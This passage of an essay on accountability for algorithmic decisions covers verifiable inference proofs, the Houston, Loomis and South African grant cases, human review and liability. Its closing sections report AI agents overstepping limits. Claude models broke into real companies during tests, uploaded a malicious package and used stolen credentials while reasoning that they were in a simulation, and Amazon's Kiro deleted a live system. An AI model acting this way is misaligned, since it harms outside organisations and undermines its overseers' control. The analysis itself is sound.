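| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per request of 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

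Making these proofs still takes a lot of computing. FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much chip time as a standard system needs to process the same text, and Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running its model. The cost in money can be modest, though. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 10,000 decisions of that length would cost about $640. But anyone who collected about 19,000 of Sable's proofs could work out the model's weights. An agency with a secret model therefore could not publish such proofs for long, and Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

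An agency could save money by publishing commitments for every decision but making proofs only for a random sample and for disputed cases. It would not know in advance which decisions would need proofs, and the commitments would stop it from changing its account of them afterwards.

### The version that the proof covers

Both FlashProve and Sable prove the result of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. AI models normally use decimals, which computers round, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the hardware handles at once. A small difference in rounding can change one word of the output, which can then change every word after it.

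Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, none matched the model's first choice at every position. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. These differences need not make a whole-number model much worse. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

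But an agency would have to decide real cases with the whole-number version. If it used the ordinary model instead, the proof would be about a different system, and some honest decisions would fail the check.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the ordinary model's calculations, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a company could falsify just under half of the calculations or of the words and still pass. The test can catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because nearly all the calculations would then be wrong. It would not protect a benefits claimant, because a dishonest agency could run the model honestly and then change "approve" to "refuse". Song states explicitly that the system cannot detect small changes of this kind.

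FlashProve has other limits. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text, and many case files are longer. Solberg notes that each proof checks only one token of the reply by default, though an optional setting covers the whole reply with a looser test. The researchers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that FlashProve's method is sound, but that proof does not cover the fast program most people would use for checking. According to Ticong, Anthropic calls the software an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

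Still, FlashProve is meant partly to address the problem of Monday's and Thursday's versions. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model she tested is the one the public gets. Infobae adds that it could help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

### Trusted hardware as an alternative

An organisation can also use a secure chip to prove what software it runs. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer controls. An inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of the version she approved.

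Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on using such hardware to protect model weights and users' data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a chip in the design checks every stage of a computer's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the results are as expected.

Companies already use this kind of check in commercial services, while zero-knowledge proofs for large models are still at the research stage. Trusted hardware can run the ordinary model, so the agency does not need a whole-number version or dozens of times as much computing for each decision.

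However, people then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and software, and on the chip not leaking its secrets through signals such as its power use. noze reports that Nvidia itself excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100 chip's security features protect against. This matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, where a customer mostly fears outsiders. An agency that wants to cheat may have the chip in its own building and as much time as it likes to tamper with it. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to run the system in a data centre that somebody else controls.

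A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the hardware, because it is valid whatever machine the agency used to make it. It is the better choice for a small rule or a high-stakes decision, but trusted hardware is more practical for now when a large model handles thousands of long files a day.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Procedural regularity does not make a rule just or lawful, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A secret rule can single out one person. For example, if a tax authority gives extra weight to people of a certain sex who live in a certain postcode and were born in a certain month, the rule may fit only one taxpayer. The authority could still apply the rule to everyone in the same way and validly prove that it had done so.

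Somebody therefore has to read the rule. An inspector could read it once, in confidence, and publish her approval of C. The proofs would then show that the agency had used the approved rule in every case they covered, so she would not have to return to check. If the agency changed the rule, it would have to publish a new commitment, and everyone would see that it differed from C.

The data may also be false. If ChoicePoint had committed to its matching rule and proved every result, its report on Catherine Taylor would have come with a valid proof that the rule linked her to another woman's criminal charge. Taylor could have found the mistake by seeing the data in the report, but not by checking the proof.

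A proof about some decisions also cannot show that an agency made no others. An official might approve a friend's claim by hand, or a manager might tell staff to ignore the system. The law could partly address this by making decisions invalid without a proof. An auditor could also compare the number of proofs with the number of payments.

Kroll and colleagues warn that a lottery's operator could add invented entrants and give their prizes to people it favours. The proof would still be valid, because the operator would have drawn correctly from a false list. They suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting, which has the same problem with invented voters.

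Leaving people out of a draw can be just as harmful. A visa applicant who finds her entry missing will complain, but a taxpayer will not complain that a friend at the tax authority removed his return from the inspection list. For inspections, somebody outside the authority therefore needs a separate count of the returns it received.

### Other properties an agency could prove

An agency can use the same method to prove that its rule has other properties, if someone first states each property precisely enough for a computer to check. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit score that would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. The lender's program calculates the score twice, once for each sex, and the proof shows that the results match. The lender could include this proof with every real decision, whereas an inspector who sends in invented applications can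 test only the cases she thinks of. Programmers can sometimes prove that a property holds for every possible input, as Airbus has done for some of its flight software.

Lena's lender told her that it would have approved her if her income had been €2,500. It could prove that the committed formula gives this result when her other data stay the same. It could still choose to mention her income and not her missed payment, unless a regulator had set a rule for choosing which explanation to give.

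An AI system's controllers could also prove how often it makes errors. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* presents a way to prove that a model with secret weights reaches a stated level of accuracy or fairness on public test data. A benefits agency could use it to prove that its model wrongly refuses no more than 5% of the eligible people in any group in the test data. But the agency should not choose the test cases itself, and independent reviewers would have to decide which people in those cases were eligible.

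Researchers are also developing proofs about how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models with up to 13 billion parameters, although it estimates the resources a proof requires by adding up measurements of separate operations.

These proofs show only that a tool meets a chosen definition of fairness. A hiring tool that ignores an applicant's sex but marks down career breaks would pass a test that switches the applicant's sex and checks whether the result changes. An employer free to decide whether a career break makes someone less qualified could choose a definition that allows the penalty, then correctly prove that its tool meets that definition.

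## Challenging a decision and making someone answer for it

An applicant may accept that the employer applied its rule correctly and still have a good complaint about the rule or the facts the employer used. To change the decision, she needs someone who will hear the complaint and can act on it.

### What a working challenge needs

A challenge can fail at any of six steps. The table shows what somebody has to know at each one.

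| Step | Information needed | Does it include the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a system played a part, who used it and who supplied it | No |
| Reasons and data | The facts that the system used about her, and the rule in outline | Partly: the features and the outline, seldom the weights or code |
| Time to respond | The deadline, and what evidence she may send | No |
| A decider who can reverse the decision | Both sides' evidence, and how much the system's output counted | Only if she disputes the calculation itself |
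| Correction for others | What caused the fault, and whom else it affected | Often, but the controlling actor or an inspector needs it, and she does not |
| Consequences for the responsible actor | Who chose the system, what they knew about its errors and what they did | Seldom |

Notice does little good if people have no time to act on it. Rubel and colleagues point out that the main American law on background checks requires employers to warn a candidate that a check may count against him, but does not specify when. An employer can comply by sending a letter that arrives too late to help, and many employers do not comply at all.

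A correction can also fail to reach everyone who uses the data. When Catherine Taylor complained about the drug charge that belonged to her namesake, ChoicePoint replied that it could not alter the sources of its data. Even if she had convinced one employer of the mistake, the next one to order an "instant" report would have received the same charge. A tenant-screening company then added charges against a third woman, Chantel Taylor of Florida.

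Courts in Texas, Wisconsin and South Africa have dealt with challenges that broke down at different steps.

### Houston: a score that nobody could check

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the system compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. In simplified form:

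index = (average progress of the teacher's pupils − state average) ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. An index of 2 or more put a teacher in the top category, and an index below −2 put her in the bottom one. If her pupils fell 3 points short of the average, a standard error of 1.51 would give her an index of −1.99, while one of 1.49 would give her −2.01 and move her into the bottom category. The teachers' expert told the court that there was no meaningful difference between two such scores.

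The district relied heavily on these categories. For several years, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also judged head teachers by whether the district met that goal.

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. The district never audited the scores. It warned teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

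Nine teachers and their union sued, arguing that the district was denying them *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss this claim, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test their own urine samples, which no longer existed.

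The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge agreed, but thought the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The judge did not find that the scores were wrong. He rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise tools and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. His ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston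 district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers said that the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Wisconsin: a secret score with warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state also believed he was the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and imposed sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

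Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the weights secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal without a dissent. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record (one listed 12 arrests). He could have disputed those answers or offered other evidence against the score.

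The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights secret
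- the scores identify groups at high risk, and cannot pick out a particular person
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates members of minorities as high risk
- nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's own population
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether Loomis's score was too high or by how much. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who admired the ruling's detail, told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

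The judges had trouble understanding the tool. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works, and that few answers were available. Northpointe offered to file a brief about it, but the court declined over her objection. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used sex: Loomis believed that being a man raised his score directly, while the state said that COMPAS only compared him with other men. The court did not settle this, but held that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

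Loomis did not get a new sentencing hearing, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to take his case. There is little evidence on how judges have used the scores since. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis that uses data from Wisconsin's prison service, finds that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. This suggests that judges depart from the scores, but it is not evidence that they do so because of the warnings.

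### South Africa: a public rule and a closed appeal

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It is now worth R370 a month, about $23. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked each application automatically against government databases and the applicant's bank account.

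This system was much simpler than the other two, and the regulations stated its rule, an income limit that has been R624 a month since August 2022. The problem was that the agency counted any deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

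The databases were also out of date. In 2020 the agency refused 2.1 million people because they appeared in the unemployment insurance records, and later said that up to 85% of those refusals (nearly 1.8 million) may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. A 2021 research report that the campaigners cited in court estimated that the checks wrongly refused 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people.

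Applicants could appeal, but the regulations did not let them submit new evidence. A woman whom the agency refused because her sister's money had passed through her account could not show the appeal body where the money came from. She would have had no way to win, even with notice, an outline of the rule and somebody to appeal to.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa ruled for them on nearly every point in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025). It struck down the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence, and defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The government had conceded that its appeal procedure was too narrow.

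He also found that the checks had a hidden purpose of keeping the number of recipients down. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but it had planned for only 10.5 million. He reached this conclusion from budgets, regulations and the government's own arguments, without needing the agency's code.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when the social development department later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The campaigners complain in the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the government chose to appeal instead of carrying out the order. Anyone the agency wrongly refused every month after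 the High Court's ruling had missed 22 payments, or R8,140, by the end of November 2026.

### When a challenge requires the mechanism

Whether a person needs access to the mechanism depends on what she says went wrong.

| Her claim | Evidence that could support it | Is access to the mechanism necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts about me are wrong | The facts the system used, and her own documents | No, once she knows which facts count |
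| The rule is unlawful or unreasonable | The rule in outline, its purpose and its effects | Only the outline |
| The system errs too often | Error rates from an independent test | No |
| Staff gave the score too much weight | Policies, targets, and records of when staff overruled it | No |
| The system misuses a fact such as my sex | How that fact enters the score, or a test that changes only that fact | Sometimes |
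| The system miscalculated my score | A second run with the same rule and data | Yes, for whoever checks it |

The South African case combined the first two claims. Loomis could also have made the first, but he does not seem to have disputed the answers in his report. His argument about sex was harder to make without access to the tool. An inspector could have run it twice on his answers, once as a man and once as a woman, but this would only have shown that sex made a difference. Somebody would have had to examine how the tool worked to learn whether it treated being male as a risk or merely compared him with other men.

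The Houston teachers' claim was of the last kind. The judge used "accuracy" to mean whether SAS had followed its own method with the right data and working software. He did not address whether the method was any good. A zero-knowledge proof could show that SAS had run a fixed method on a fixed set of data, but not that the data were right. Somebody independent would also have had to check the records, including those of other teachers, because the system compared pupils across the state and a mistake in one teacher's records could change another's score.

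That person could have been an expert bound to secrecy rather than the teacher, provided that SAS handed over everything the expert needed to re-run the analysis. The teachers defeated the district's attempt to end their case even though nobody had seen the full mechanism, because the judge treated the lack of any check as the violation. On this reasoning, an organisation may keep a score secret from the people it rates, but it may not make their jobs depend on it unless an outsider can verify it.

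Loomis lost because the higher court in Wisconsin accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. The Texas judge mentioned the case in a footnote and described the COMPAS score as a factor that did not determine the sentence. The Houston district had also said that its score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider, but the Texas judge did not believe it, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores.

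Nobody can test that statement, and a judge may not know how much a score influenced him. The Texas approach is more reliable because it looks at what an organisation rewards and records. But Loomis had a weaker case in other ways, because he had done badly under supervision before and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

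### How responsibility gets lost

Several parties produced or used Loomis's scores, and each could blame another. Northpointe had built COMPAS for the prison service. The prison service attached the scores to the report and cautioned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge said they had made no difference. If the scores were wrong and did affect the sentence, it is hard to say which party should answer for it.

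In Houston, the school district used its vendor's secrecy to protect itself. When teachers asked for the method, the district replied that it did not have it. The vendor, SAS, had not dismissed anyone. Patients refused under WISeR have a similar problem working out who is responsible among the vendors, the contractors and the agency that wrote the rules.

Public bodies can also avoid answering for a decision by shifting responsibility to each other. The South African judge criticised the social development ministry and SASSA for leaving much of the case to the finance ministry, which argued that the country could not afford more. He held that the law makes the social development minister responsible for grant policy. The finance minister must agree where money is involved, but may not dictate rules that exclude people from the grant.

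Blame can also fall on the person closest to the decision. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, a human operator with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its builders. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed, but investigators still faulted them.

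The property manager who turned down Mikhail Arroyo was in this position because her employer had hidden the record she was supposed to verify. Some head teachers in Houston may have been too. Teachers there alleged that the district made supervisors adjust classroom ratings to fit the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides for a genuine dispute. If the allegation was true, the district could say that a human had assessed every teacher, even though that assessment was partly copied from the score.

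### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Organisations often answer complaints about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. That is a safeguard only if the person notices when the system is wrong.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images when they needed to overrule the suggestion.

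In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. We can't infer much about any particular office from an average over such different tasks, but it is evidence against the assumption that adding a reviewer always improves a decision.

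Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported a more encouraging case in 2020. A fault had caused Allegheny County's child-protection tool to show some wrong scores, and the staff who took calls were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. These workers had their own information about each family and the authority to depart from the tool's scores. The radiologists also had expertise, but they had only the image to check the suggestion against.

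Knowing how often staff overrule a system is not enough to judge how well they review its decisions. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that the state's prison service expects its staff to disagree with a risk tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but this figure is a prediction, not a measurement. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong, and staff reverse 100 of them. If they reverse only mistakes, 100 mistakes remain. If they choose at random, they will correct about 20 mistakes and spoil about 80 good decisions, leaving about 260 mistakes. Reversals improve the results only if more than half of them are right. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore have independent people check a sample of the reversals and of the decisions that staff left alone.

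### Remedies

One remedy is to require that, before a system is used, an official is named who must answer for it. A court or parliament would then know whom to call. The official needs access to the system's error rates and the power to suspend it, or they will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In South Africa, a named official at SASSA could have explained the bank checks but could not have changed the budget that encouraged them. The court or parliament would still have needed to question ministers about the budget.

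Another way is to hold the deployer responsible no matter what the vendor conceals. Johnson cites a principle of the US Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that institutions should answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use even when they cannot explain in detail how those decisions were reached. The Houston ruling worked this way for a public employer. The practical effect comes before the contract is signed. A district that knows it will lose any case about a score it can't verify has reason to demand audit rights, and the vendor must grant them or lose the sale.

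Some vendors may prefer to lose the sale, as the union's account of Houston suggests, leaving the deployer without a product that might have been useful. That loss seems acceptable when the decision is a dismissal or a prison sentence, but probably not when the system sorts routine enquiries, where a mistake does little harm.

A court can also reverse the burden of proof. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, but how his score used that factor was a trade secret. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has partly reversed the burden with its presumption about credit scores. A broader rule might require the person to show only that she received a poor score and an unfavourable decision. The deployer would then have to prove that the score was correct or that it would have made the same decision for other reasons.

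The rule would achieve nothing if a deployer could satisfy it merely by saying that other factors affected the decision, because the deployer might then add a stock sentence to that effect to every letter. Courts could ask for records from before the complaint, and for figures on how often people with the same score got a different result.

None of these three cases produced compensation for the people affected. Loomis lost his case. The Houston teachers asked the court to forbid the use of the scores and did not claim damages. The South African judge awarded the campaigners their legal costs, but quoted an earlier ruling that people harmed by unlawful administration ordinarily get a public remedy, such as a corrected decision, rather than a private claim for money.

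Individual payments also do little to change an organisation's behaviour if few people complain. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people a grant of R370 a month for a year, saving R4.44 million. If one person in 500 challenges the refusal and wins, the agency pays back R8,880. Even if it had to pay those people ten times what it owed them, it would keep 98% of the money. Once a forum finds a fault that affects many people, the agency should have to look for everyone else affected and repay them without waiting for complaints. It can do this without telling them how its system works, because it already has the records.

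### Cost and delay

Reviewing decisions properly takes a lot of staff time. In March 2023, 14 million South Africans applied for the grant and SASSA approved 8.3 million, so it refused about 5.7 million. If one in ten of those refused had appealed with new evidence, and each appeal took 15 minutes of staff time, the agency would have needed about 142,500 hours, or nearly 900 full-time staff for a month. An agency could reduce this work considerably by fixing the databases that cause many of the errors, and by asking applicants to explain suspicious deposits before refusing their applications.

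The government's main objection was that a narrower definition of income would raise spending on the grant to as much as R60 billion a year, compared with a budget of R33.6 billion for 2024/25. Finance officials also defended the bank check as the only reliable way to keep out people who were not entitled to the money. The judge accepted that a programme of this size runs a huge risk of abuse, but thought that the state could not save money by shutting out people who were entitled to help. He called the estimates of extra cost highly speculative. He left the size of the grant to ministers, but ordered them to produce a plan.

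That division seems right. Parliament can decide openly that the country can afford only a smaller grant, or one for fewer people, and voters can hold it to account. If officials limit spending to the same total by tolerating wrongful refusals, the people who lose out are those whose records happen to be out of date, and nobody has to justify why it was them.

Delay is a harder problem, because court cases take years and the controlling actor can often carry on meanwhile. The Houston union sued in 2014 and settled in 2017, after the district had stopped using the scores. The South African government asked for about two years to fix the problems. The judge thought this far too long for people who did not know where their next meal would come from, and gave the government four months to deliver its plans. The appeal has since taken most of the two years he refused to allow, and it has delayed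 other reforms. allAfrica reports that the finance ministry insisted on pausing a proposed permanent income support policy until the appeal is decided.

A forum can shift some of the burden of delay onto the organisation by ordering temporary measures. The campaigners had suggested one as a fallback, under which SASSA would have ignored the results of the bank checks until it had fixed the checks. Some people would then have received money they were not entitled to, which would have given the government a reason to hurry.

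## Accountability when the controllers do not understand the system either

SAS could have explained how it scored Houston's teachers, and Northpointe how it scored Eric Loomis, but both kept their methods secret. The developer of a large neural network may be unable to give such an explanation. If nobody could have foreseen what the network would do, holding anyone responsible may seem unfair.

### The responsibility gap

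Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced this problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. To have that control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
3. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular case.
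4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it does in that case.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the manual how it will behave. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible.

A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but not what the lifts will do on a given morning. The system also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve.

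Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concluded that the gap would widen as people relied more on these machines.

### What the controllers still decide

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly warning of their dangers, but calls this "a different point". It is the main point for accountability, because a forum asks what the actor did. The manufacturer decided to let the system learn in an occupied building. It could have added a fixed rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes, or an alarm for when somebody does. It can explain and defend those decisions even if it cannot say why the lift did not go to the 34th floor.

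*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that companies can hide such decisions by calling a system autonomous. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in an online service, deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But somebody had also decided to let an agent use those permissions, and Amazon had never extended to agents its rule that two people must approve a change.

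A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. It did not need to know why the chatbot had produced the wrong answer. Medsker and Virmani caution that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it.

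People can also foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The lift manufacturer could foresee that a system learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting, even though it could not foresee the executive's missed meeting. Courts deciding whether somebody was careless generally ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events.

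This reply does not remove the gap entirely. If a developer tests a system thoroughly, limits what it can do and watches it closely, and the system still causes a kind of harm that no expert had considered, nobody deserves blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the gap into four problems, only one of which is about blame. The others concern people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, officials' duty to answer to the public, and engineers' awareness of their duty to prevent harm. A blameless developer can still explain what it did, and a forum can still order it to stop.

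### Blame and liability

Blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly, and it normally requires that she foresaw the harm or should have. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and the law can impose it without blame, which lawyers call *strict liability*. For example, somebody who keeps a tiger may have to pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if she built a good cage and had no reason to expect an escape. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he moves too quickly from claiming that nobody is to blame to claiming that nobody should pay.

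Strict liability also gives a controlling actor a reason to be careful when no forum could say exactly what it should have done. In a hypothetical example, a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €50 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is €50,000. Isolating the test properly would cost €20,000. A developer that must pay for any damage saves money on average by isolating the test. If the outsiders had to prove carelessness and could not, the developer would save money by not isolating it.

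The incentive fails if the developer cannot pay. A developer with assets of only €10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is €10,000, less than the cost of isolation. The law could require insurance, but money is a poor remedy for deaths, and no insurer could cover a large enough disaster.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and has since withdrawn it. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Without the directive, fault-based claims depend largely on national law.

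The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 offers a partial remedy. It covers software, does not require fault, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help CK with her phone contract. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which brings a version of Matthias's gap back into the law.

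In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If a model broke into someone's computers, the victim would not have to show that the developer intended it. The protection would be much stronger if the developer could not avoid liability by proving it had taken reasonable care. The bill is only a discussion draft and had one Republican backer in early December.

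### How Anthropic explained four break-ins

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, faced this problem in 2026 when their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, Anthropic published a long assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models.

In each incident, Anthropic was testing how well a model could attack computer systems. It gave the model an imaginary scenario and asked it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The seven runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

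Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It registered an account on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that fifteen real systems installed. It then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its imaginary target. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that they were real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined in less depth, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

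Anthropic had first reported three of these incidents on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training to behave well. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted those statements as sincere.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record with different evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

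Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it did identify a decision for which it was responsible. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released it even though it had scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, against 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst.

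Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another relevant decision. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month so that staff could fix flawed ones and rebuild the review process. By then it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings that a task was flawed. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. Someone who doesn't understand neural networks can still ask whether the company should have imposed the freeze sooner.

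This is a fuller explanation than CK or the Houston teachers got, and parts of it are damaging to Anthropic. But the company investigated itself, chose what to publish and released only one of the transcripts.

### Who received the explanation

Anthropic published its account to everyone, but in Bovens's sense a forum must be able to question the actor and judge its answers. The main recipients differed a good deal in what they could do:

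| Recipient | What it could learn | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What Anthropic published | Criticise the company or stop using its products |
| The organisations the models broke into | That a break-in had occurred, and how | Repair their systems, and perhaps sue |
| METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models | Transcripts, and confidential information from staff | Question the company's explanation |
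| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing through compulsory incident reports | Nothing under the reporting rules |

At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have complained if Anthropic had stayed silent.

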